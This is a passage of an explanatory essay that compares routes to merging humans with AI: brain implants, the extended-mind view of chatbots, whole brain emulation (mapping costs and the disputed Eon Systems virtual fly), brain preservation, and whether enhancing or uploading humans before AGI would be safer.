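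Software might learn to do some of this. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink took a model trained on one participant, changed about 1 per cent of its internal settings, and used it for a second participant, for whom it worked better than their existing decoder. But that model was for cursor control, and moving a pointer to the left is about the same task for everybody, whereas two people may understand a theorem quite differently.

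Bostrom questioned whether an implant would be needed even if the brain could learn to read it, much as a baby learns to use its eyes. If a brain can learn to find patterns in a new stream of signals, he asked, why not show the signals on a screen?

The best answer is that a screen only delivers information to the eyes, and the person then has to notice it, connect it with other things and remember it. An implant might help at those later stages. It could detect that someone was trying to recall a name and supply it just as their own memory would, or keep twenty steps of an argument available when the person could hold only a few in mind. Hampson's memory experiment worked roughly this way, by strengthening a step that happens after seeing. Kurzweil's extra neocortex would be an extreme version, in which most of the thinking happens outside the skull and only the results pass through conscious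 thought, which has limited capacity.

Nobody knows how to build such an interface. Jiang argues that practical skills cannot be uploaded like files, because playing the piano depends on a particular pair of hands and on years of correcting mistakes. He leaves open whether factual or abstract knowledge could be uploaded. To add to someone's reasoning, engineers would need to know how the brain represents an unfinished argument, and they still find it hard to decode a single word that a person is trying to say.

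Even if a brain-computer interface could join a person to a machine intelligence, Bostrom would still be right that an artificial brain does not need a human attached. That objection is decisive for someone who only wants a problem solved. It is less decisive for Moravec's explorer, who wants to understand the solution himself and would gladly accept surgery if the understanding really became his. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts, however, that the person who came out of the surgery would still be him.

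### Have phones and chatbots already merged us with machines?

Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun, because phones told people what to do and search engines decided what they thought. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had presented a more careful version of this idea in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. On this view, a thing outside the skull can be part of a mind if it works as we would expect part of a mind to work.

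"The Extended Mind" counts only some tools as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can easily look things up in it, and trusts what he finds without checking. He also wrote each entry himself because he accepted it as true at the time.

In "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025), Clark applied the idea to chatbots. He argued that human minds have always been hybrids of brains and tools, and that people have worried about the tools at least since Plato complained about writing. One of his examples was that professional Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared. But he said that people need to get much better at judging what to trust and when.

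This advice makes it harder to treat a chatbot like Otto's notebook, which Otto doesn't check. A user who checks a chatbot's answers, as Clark recommends, is treating it as an adviser. If he instead believes whatever it writes, he is closer to Otto, but he has let a company's product determine his beliefs. Otto had also accepted every entry before he relied on it, whereas a chatbot produces claims its user has never considered, and the company can replace the model overnight.

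Clark and Chalmers may still be right about some tools. A person who has kept the same notes for decades and thinks with them every day might lose something like a part of their mind if the notes burned. Whether we call the notes part of the mind matters less than what the person can do. How well people and AI systems perform together is an empirical question, and a team can do well even if one member understands very little. A mathematician with all 17 million lines of Alpöge's code on her phone could look up any line as easily as Otto finds his address, but she would still not know why the theorem was true.

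## Could a human brain be copied into a computer?

Uploading would get around the slow connection between brain and machine by moving the whole mind into the machine. Most proposals for doing this depend on whole brain emulation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published the first detailed technical roadmap for it in 2008. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed what had happened since. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem, and they divide it into three tasks:

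1. Record the activity of a living brain, to learn how its neurons behave.
2. Map its structure after death, to learn which neurons connect to which. The result is a connectome.
3. Build a computer model from both kinds of data, run it, and connect it to a real or simulated body.

Mapping destroys the brain, so anyone who wants both kinds of data from the same individual has to do the recording first.

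### Copying and imitating

A program could imitate a person without containing anything like that person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues, following the 2008 roadmap, call a model a simulation if it produces the right outputs by any means, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would have the memory or say that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. Moravec's wearable computer would have the same weakness, even after a lifetime of observing its owner.

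The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because an emulation only has to match the brain's causal processes at a chosen level of detail, and that level could be very crude. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore set minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation and treat its accuracy as a separate question. They also reserve the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons.

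### How far each task has got

To record many neurons at once, researchers usually alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when they are active, and film them through a microscope. The films typically have one to thirty frames per second, which is too slow to show every signal. Electrodes are fast enough, but even in animals they pick up a few thousand neurons at most. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

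To map a brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once | Best wiring map | Best models |
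|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half | Complete, for about ten worms | 136 neurons that steer a simulated worm |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80 per cent | Whole brain in draft | Single circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Complete, for both sexes | Whole brain, for a few behaviours |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent | Patches of cortex |
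| Human | 86 billion | Hundreds | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent | Human-sized networks with made-up wiring |

Mapping made the most obvious progress in 2026. In September, Januszewski and Jain (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, more neurons than any earlier brain map.

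The new zebrafish maps may be more useful for emulation. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a joint project with Harvard and Google, combines a draft map of about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old fish with recordings of the same fish's brain activity while it was behaving. Such matched data are extremely rare. The map still has errors, and correcting them will take about 35 person-years. A second fish map, from Harvard and Google, includes 187,053 cell bodies. It also labels about 41,000 cells by the chemical they use to signal, which indicates whether they excite or inhibit other cells.

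McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* estimates that a complete map of the mouse brain is another 10 to 15 years away. Recording activity across the whole mouse brain may take much longer, if anyone ever manages it. Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can make out single cells only in the outer millimetre or so. Recording also has to be done while the animal is alive, so it can't rely on slow instruments the way mapping a dead brain can. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of large brains to get far ahead of recordings.

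The human models sound more advanced than they are. In 2021, a Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons, about as many as in a human cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The team had no wiring map, so it used statistical rules to decide which neurons to connect, and the model therefore doesn't copy any particular person's cerebellum.

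### What a map of one human brain would cost

The largest human sample mapped in this much detail is a piece of cortex that surgeons removed from a woman during an operation for epilepsy. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the map in 2024. The sample is about one cubic millimetre, or about 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. (The 2025 report also gives a figure of 0.000001 per cent, which doesn't fit the volume.) The images filled 1.4 petabytes, or 1,400 one-terabyte drives. Software found about 16,000 neurons, but the first release included only 104 that people had fully proofread.

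The storage needed for a whole brain follows from its volume. If each point in the image is a cube 10 nanometres across and takes up two bytes, then one cubic millimetre needs

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 × 2 bytes = 2 petabytes

and a brain of 1 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres needs 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. One compression method can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, apparently without making the neurons harder to trace, and that would bring the total down to around 20 million one-terabyte drives. It would be a huge archive, but probably not an impossible one.

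The cost of mapping has fallen a long way. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100. At that price, a human brain would cost

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion

which is more than the US government spends in a year.

The real price would be higher, because human neurons are harder to map than those of a baby fish. On average, a human brain has about seventeen times as much tissue to photograph per neuron as a larval zebrafish brain. Human neurons also have longer and more complicated branches, so the software has more chances to make mistakes. Experts working on the epilepsy sample spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At $30 an hour, that comes to more than $100 per neuron, not including the cost of microscopes. Correcting 86 billion neurons at that rate would take 150 million years of full-time work.

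Proofreading costs could fall fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the latest AI methods reduce the most important errors by about 90% or more, which could bring the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre down to about the cost of photographing it. The research organisation E11 Bio has another approach, which makes each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, like a barcode. If the software loses track of a branch, it can look for the same barcode further on. In a test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But it requires putting new genes into the neurons of a living animal, which would be much harder to do throughout a human brain.

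Microscopes would still have to photograph all the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the electron microscopes that one current project uses. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take more than 100,000 of these microscopes. Expansion microscopy might be cheaper. It soaks the tissue in a gel that swells, so that an ordinary light microscope can show details that would otherwise be too small.

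The price would have to fall to ten cents a neuron for the whole map to cost $8.6 billion, which a large government might conceivably pay once. That is a thousandfold reduction, compared with about 165-fold over the last forty years. It could happen, especially if AI does most of the labor, but even at that price, not many people could afford uploading.

### Why a wiring map is not enough

Even if mapping someone's brain cost nothing, the map would not show how to make the brain run on a computer. Scientists have had a wiring map of the worm C. elegans since 1986 but still have no working emulation of the animal. Davy Deng, who is trying to build one at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that this failure shows that a wiring map alone doesn't contain enough information.

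A standard simple model of a neuron shows what is missing. It treats the neuron as a leaky container that adds up its inputs:

τ × dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + input

V is the voltage across the cell's outer membrane, V₀ is the voltage at rest, and τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and passes a signal to all the neurons it connects to. The map shows which neurons those are, but not the threshold, τ, or how strongly each connection pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down. Those depend on molecules that electron microscopes mostly can't detect.

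Modellers can adjust the missing numbers until the model behaves like the animal. Researchers tuned the connections in BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 worm neurons, until its activity resembled real recordings, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food. But the neuroscientist Eve Marder has shown that many different settings can produce the same activity. A model with the wrong settings might therefore match every recording and still fail in a new situation, as the diary model does.

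Some signals between neurons don't follow the wiring. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch.

The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain out of leaky neurons like the one above. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, the contact points between two neurons, and used software to guess whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. So a map plus rough guesses can explain some instincts, at least in a fly. The worm may be unusually hard to model, because many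 of its neurons don't fire in the ordinary way and it relies heavily on drifting chemicals.

An instinct is much the same in every fly, however, and an upload would need to capture what is unique to one person. Researchers can combine recordings from thousands of worms, but they can't fill in somebody's memories from other people's brains. Nor could they record all 86 billion of a person's neurons before mapping them. They would have to infer how each neuron behaved from its structure and molecules, using rules learned from small animals in which they can measure everything. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning such rules first, but nobody knows yet how well rules from a worm or a fish would apply to a person.

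### How much detail matters

The more detail a model needs, the harder emulation becomes. The 2008 roadmap estimated that simulating a network of simple firing neurons the size of a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's separate parts would take about 10²², and adding the neurons' metabolic chemistry would take about 10²⁵. Most people at the workshop behind the roadmap thought one of these three levels would be enough, although a few suspected that emulation might require modelling individual protein complexes.

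If simple neurons are enough, computers are no longer the main obstacle. The largest supercomputers already exceed 10¹⁸ operations per second. Memory is a tighter limit than speed, but by the 2025 report's figures for mouse neurons, 86 billion of them would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit on 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. AI companies run much bigger clusters. Sending signals between that many chips fast enough would be another problem. If an emulation also had to include the chemistry of metabolism, it would need ten million times as much computing power as a network of simple neurons.

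Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a copy would need. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them in 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in how neurons connect and how strong the connections are, rather than of molecular details. But most also said that reading a memory from a brain would require measuring the types and positions of at least some individual molecules. These answers are compatible, since the strength of a connection depends on the molecules in it, but they suggest that most neuroscientists would not consider a wiring map alone to be enough.

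Many neurons receive their inputs at tiny bumps called dendritic spines. On some neurons, these spines disappear when the tissue is cooled and return in the same places when it warms up. Patients can keep their memories after surgeons cool them enough to stop the brain's electrical activity. If the patients' spines also disappear, something else must record where the spines belong, and an emulation might have to copy that too.

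Expansion microscopy can label around 20 kinds of protein in the same piece of tissue, but a synapse contains hundreds. The worm may be the best animal for settling the dispute, because researchers could add one kind of detail at a time to a complete model and see which kinds matter.

### The fly that had supposedly been uploaded

Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, wants to emulate brains "so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence", in the words of a slogan quoted in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay critical of the company. In early March 2026, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards some banana, stopped to clean itself and then ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. A couple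 of days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation research.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which followed on 10 March, is much more modest. It describes a combination of existing models, including Shiu's fly brain and a detailed virtual body called NeuroMechFly. They work together in a loop:

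1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar under the fly's foot, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The model calculates how the activity spreads through the brain over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The program checks a handful of neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into a simple instruction, such as to turn or to groom.
4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The fly's new position changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

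So the brain model doesn't move the legs itself. A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons, but Eon's team used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. The simulated fly's vision has little effect on what it does. It also can't learn, and it mostly lacks internal states such as hunger. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That is a sensible way to predict where a car will go, but a brain emulation is supposed to simulate the mechanisms that produce behaviour as well.

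Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues replied with *The digital sphinx*. They attached a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two, rewarding it when the body moved like a real fly. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so walking is very poor evidence that a virtual animal has the right brain. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly brains at Janelia, said that even a random network might have produced a walking fly if someone had connected it to the body the way Eon did.

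Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering and co-wrote the 2025 report, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Scientists who reviewed *The digital sphinx* for the journal *eLife* thought the warning was justified but found faults in the experiment. Brunton's team hadn't checked whether random or shuffled wiring would work equally well. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. The sphinx also doesn't exactly copy Eon's method, because Eon says it picked command neurons that earlier experiments had linked to particular behaviours.

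The wiring map may well help determine when Eon's fly feeds or grooms. But Shiu's model had already predicted those behaviors in 2024 without a body, so the video added little evidence about the brain. A better test would be to shuffle the connections and run the same program again. If the shuffled fly found and ate the banana just as well, the wiring map would be contributing nothing to that behavior.

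### Preserving a brain until someone can copy it

People who expect to die before uploading is possible could have their brains preserved in the hope of being uploaded later. The best-studied method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published in 2015 after testing it on rabbits and pigs. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels, which locks the brain's proteins in place within minutes. They then slowly add a kind of antifreeze and cool the brain to about −135 °C, where it solidifies like glass without forming damaging ice crystals. No known technique can revive a brain after fixation, so the method is useful only to someone who would accept a copy.

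Under good conditions, the method preserves the connections between neurons, and it should keep most proteins and other large molecules in place. However, it stops all electrical activity and eliminates the differences in electric charge across cell membranes. Patients have kept their memories after deep cooling, which suggests that long-term memory can survive without constant electrical activity.

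Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the neuroscientists in their survey to imagine that technicians had preserved an animal's brain perfectly in this way.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Would the brain retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41 per cent |
| Could someone in theory build an emulation with the animal's memories, using recordings from other members of its species? | 40 per cent |
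| Could they do so with recordings from the animal's own brain cells? | 62 per cent |

Answers to the first question clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so many respondents were fairly confident that the memories would be there and many were fairly confident of the opposite, which the median does not show. The first two medians are also oddly close, since building a whole emulation should require far more information than reading a few memories. Some respondents may not have thought very hard about the difference, and a few admitted in their comments that they were speculating wildly.

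The survey had other weaknesses. Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists replied. The specialists were less hopeful about decoding memories, with a median estimate of 30 per cent against 50 per cent for the rest, but only 33 of them took part and the difference could be due to chance. One of the survey's authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes this kind of preservation, but the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory. The results are good evidence that many neuroscientists take the idea seriously, but weak evidence that it would work, because nobody has read a memory from a preserved brain. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125, so a brain preserved today might have to be stored for about a century.

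Real deaths are also messier than the hypothetical one in the survey. Once the heart stops, brain cells begin to die and synapses may be lost, so technicians would get the best results by starting before death or immediately after it. US law on this is unclear, according to a later survey of 334 American doctors reported by epocrates, a medical news service. Someone who chose to start before death would give up the rest of their life. In return, if the median neuroscientist is right and nothing goes wrong, they would have a 40 per cent chance that their brain contained enough information for a copy, which somebody in the future would still have to build.

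## Which would come first, and would changing humans first be safer?

If the median neuroscientist is right, the first human emulation is about a century away. AI that matches people at most mental work will probably arrive much sooner.

METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tracks progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. Anthropic estimates in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the figure doubles roughly every four months. Forecasters still disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in nearly every kind of mental work, will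 arrive. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent, with a median date of 2050 if it does arrive by then. Their definition was demanding, and the Institute thinks its median expert is underestimating progress.

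| Event | Whose forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | Metaculus users | 2032 |
| AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every desk job | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
| First researchers with strongly enhanced genes | An advocate and a sceptic | 2051 to 2076 |
| Emulation of a worm | Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 | 2045 |
| Emulation of a mouse | The same neuroscientists | 2065 |
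| Emulation of a human | The same neuroscientists | 2125 |

The enhancement dates are the least reliable because they come from two guesses in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on human intelligence amplification (HIA). One advocate thought that spending $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. The children would then need 20 to 25 years to become researchers. A sceptic guessed that a gain of only 20 to 30 IQ points would take about fifty years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up before trying anything stronger.

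On these middle estimates, AI arrives 75 to 93 years before human emulation, and between one and more than forty years before the enhanced researchers. The real gap could be much smaller or larger, since the median neuroscientist gave human emulation a 10 per cent chance by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance only by 2200. Emulation could come first only if AI is unusually slow and neuroscience unusually fast. Saad (2025) also calls progress on detailed brain emulation modest compared with progress in AI, and thinks emulation may take decades.

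Anyone who wants humans to change first will therefore probably have to hold AI back, speed up the work on brains, or both.

### Enhancing people during a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, began by trying to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral, and changed course around 2003 after deciding he was wrong. MIRI now wants the major governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) called its own policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but less unlikely than any other plan it knew of. In a late 2023 poll of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

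Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, would use a halt to make some people more intelligent. They made this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplements. The enhanced people would work on alignment, the problem of building an AI whose aims are safe for humans, so that the halt could end. One supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, compares today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge of how to make gold from an exciting mistake. Chemists could learn from failed experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a failed attempt at superintelligence would kill everyone, so researchers would have to know beforehand that their method worked. Their example is Einstein, who did something like this when he worked out general relativity from sparse evidence. They think people one or two steps beyond him might do it reliably.

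Enhancement would have to achieve much less under this plan than Moravec wanted, because the researchers would only need to understand how to build a safe superintelligence, not keep up with one. They would have ordinary human brains and emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution, but they admit that such a group might still try to seize power. Bostrom also liked this order. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he called enhancing human biology first "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence.

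The obvious difficulty is that governments would have to halt AI for at least a quarter of a century, and probably much longer. Even on the advocate's guess, enhanced researchers would not start work until the 2050s, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they might then need years or decades to solve the problem. The nearest precedent, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has lasted since 1970, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested bombs since then. A halt on superintelligence might fail if a single country broke it. People who are old now, including any of Moravec's would-be explorers, might also die before the halt ended.

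Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the world has to stop AI whatever people choose to do next, and that those who dislike enhancement can still support a halt. They say their plan cannot run alongside an AI race, because no group of enhanced researchers would beat the AI companies in six years. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* pointed out a tension between two prediction markets. In one, the leading explanation of how AGI might turn out well was that the world had stopped it long enough to develop enhancement, uploading or something similar. In the other, forecasters thought uploading was very unlikely to come before AGI.

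Might it be worth working on enhancement even without a halt? Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that changing children's genes would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years. But he thinks nobody should be sure that it will. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it has not already arrived, and that it kills everyone unless enhanced people have found a way to prevent this. If they could do so in 40 years instead of 50, the risk of extinction would fall by

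0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, it would fall by about one point.

The arithmetic is correct, and a one-point cut in the risk of extinction would be worth a lot of money. But the same model gives AGI an 87 per cent chance of arriving within the first 40 years, so the enhanced researchers would usually be too late. The calculation also assumes that they would succeed. It supports spending more on a neglected field, but it does not show that enhancement would probably prevent extinction.

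Some people who worry about AGI want a faster method that works on adults. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would be better but expects it to take decades too. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from living people, whereas someone who tries a new brain treatment might wait a year for one data point. Adult brains have also lost much of their flexibility.

### Would cleverer people just build AI faster?

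Benson-Tilsen devotes most of *HIA and X-risk part 2* to this objection. He distinguishes large training runs, which governments can detect by their chips and electricity use, from theoretical work that someone can do on an ordinary computer. The theoretical work depends most on difficult new ideas, so cleverer people would speed it up most, and it is also the hardest to regulate. Making laws takes patient explanation and negotiation, which a few geniuses could speed up less.

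Alignment might gain less from human enhancement than AI development does. AI developers can try many ideas at once and see which ones work, but some of the most important alignment problems may appear only in a system that is already dangerous. Moderately clever people can do a lot of useful AI development, while alignment may need extraordinarily clever people who are also wise and willing to doubt themselves. Genetic selection for IQ would not necessarily produce wisdom or self-doubt. Benson-Tilsen compares the danger to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

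In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he begins his reply with what philosophers call the reversal test, asking whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. If it wouldn't, and it seems unlikely that people now have exactly the safest level of intelligence, then making them more intelligent should help. But the first premise is doubtful, because less intelligent people would surely have taken longer to invent AI and might not have managed it at all.

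Benson-Tilsen also expects sufficiently clever AI researchers to see the danger and stop, but the evidence so far is discouraging. As MIRI notes, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that treated the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, and their companies kept building. They may have understood the risk and thought that somebody else would build AI if they didn't. More intelligence wouldn't remove that incentive, though Benson-Tilsen hopes there would be less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases and creating wealth.

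A halt would weaken the objection, because enhanced people could not legally use their new ideas to train a large model. But they could still have those ideas, and the halt would have to last until they had also solved alignment.

### Copying a brain first

An emulation could help with the same work without having to grow up. If a computer ran a team of emulated researchers at a hundred times human speed, they could do a century of thinking about alignment in a year. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon expected that people would still go on to build other kinds of AI, but that emulations might help them do it safely.

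In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three possible advantages of this order, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of that part of the book.

One reason emulations might be safer than a new kind of AI is that people know roughly how human minds behave. Friends could talk to an emulation and ask whether it still seemed like the person they knew, which nobody can do with a new kind of AI. But the comparison becomes less useful once someone edits the copy, and the emulations most capable of dealing with a superintelligence would probably need the most editing.

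Another is that human values should come with the copy, so nobody has to write them down. Bostrom doubted this for two reasons. Many humans aren't very nice, and a copy might be accurate enough to do useful work before it was accurate enough to preserve the person's character. He expected cruder methods to produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before anyone could copy a whole personality.

Finally, emulations might bring change more slowly, since at first they would be faster and more numerous than people but not much cleverer. Slower change would give everyone else more time to react, but it would also give rival groups time to catch up, and Bostrom thought competition between them could be dangerous.

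The strongest practical objection to pursuing brain emulation first is that what researchers learn along the way could let them build neuromorphic AI sooner. Bostrom thought this would probably happen. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain, so it would not inherit anybody's values. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Daniel Eth, reports that Bostrom considered it less safe than either emulation or AI built from scratch. Eth preferred emulation to AI built from scratch, even if people would have to face other AI later.

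*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the objection, arguing that a full human emulation would be very helpful but that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be bad. An AI company could use a single discovery about how the brain learns, while an emulation needs nearly everything, including whatever makes a person kind. Researchers might fill the gaps by training the model until it performed well, which could produce something that behaves like a person for thirty seconds and then gradually becomes less human. Keeping the work secret until it was finished would require a large project that never leaked. Flourish, a company with $500 million of funding, is already looking for the brain's "core algorithm".

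The neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg were less worried. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports their view that the research might not help AI developers much, since it need not depend on understanding the brain's algorithms. That is plausible for wiring maps but less so for a complete emulation, which also needs rules for how neurons behave. Still, AI companies have made enormous progress without those rules, and even the critical essay finds little sign that neuroscience has contributed much so far. If AGI arrives in the 2030s by its present route, a discovery about the brain in the 2060s will hardly matter, but emulation will not have come first either.

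Even accurate copies could be dangerous. One commenter on MIRI's update argued that the nicest human, after millions of subjective years at superhuman speed, might destroy everyone else by accident, perhaps in a physics experiment. Others suggested uploading many different people and enhancing them slowly, so that no one got too far ahead. That would help if the people running the computers could enforce the slow pace.

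Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, found that the danger depends on when emulation arrives and the order of the discoveries behind it. They thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they thought it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because more emulations would start out together. Computer security would also matter a great deal. An owner who could protect a computer could control how many copies ran on it, but if processing time were easy to steal, emulation could upset the balance of power between countries.

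Their advice to hurry looks hard to follow now that computers may already be fast enough. If we gain the missing knowledge in 2125, the first emulation could probably run very fast and in many copies almost immediately.

### Facing two transitions instead of one

Emulation first would mean living through two dangerous changes, the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of other AI. Whether this is safer depends on how much the emulations reduce the second danger. The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works:

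- *p* is the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, say 20 per cent.
- *e* is the risk from the arrival of emulations, say 5 per cent.
- *q* is the risk from other AI if emulations already exist.

With AI first, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − *p*. With emulation first, people must get through both changes, so emulation first is safer only if

(1 − *e*) × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

which means that

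*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *e*) = 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.158

The emulations would have to reduce the later risk by roughly a fifth, from 20 per cent to below about 15.8 per cent. If the arrival of emulations carried a 10 per cent risk, they would have to reduce the later risk to below 11.1 per cent. If their arrival carried a 20 per cent risk, developing emulations first could not be safer even if it removed all the later risk.

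It seems possible that developing emulations first would cut the risk from the later transition to other AI by a fifth. Emulations could already think quickly, so new AI would have less of a head start over them, and the group leading in emulation might have time to build other AI without racing anyone. But rival groups of emulations might race each other. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that the overall effect was unclear because a second transition would follow.

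The formula also assumes that a project to build emulations actually produces them. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that it produces neuromorphic AI first, with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk would then be

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95*q*)

To keep this below 20 per cent, *q* would have to be under about 5.3 per cent. If the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first rose to 60 per cent or more, the project would not reduce the total risk, however helpful the emulations were. These numbers are as arbitrary as the others, but they illustrate why advocates of emulation need to take the spillover seriously.

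### If AI comes first

Few people argue that building AI first is the safest way to merge. It will probably happen if nobody stops it, and it has some appeal for people who would otherwise die before slower research succeeds.

AI might also make uploading arrive much sooner. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that can speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, about as much as human emulation may need. AI could correct wiring maps, design better microscopes and work out how neurons behave, although building the microscopes and running experiments on living animals would still take time. An AI that arrived in 2032 might therefore make uploading possible in the 2030s or 2040s.

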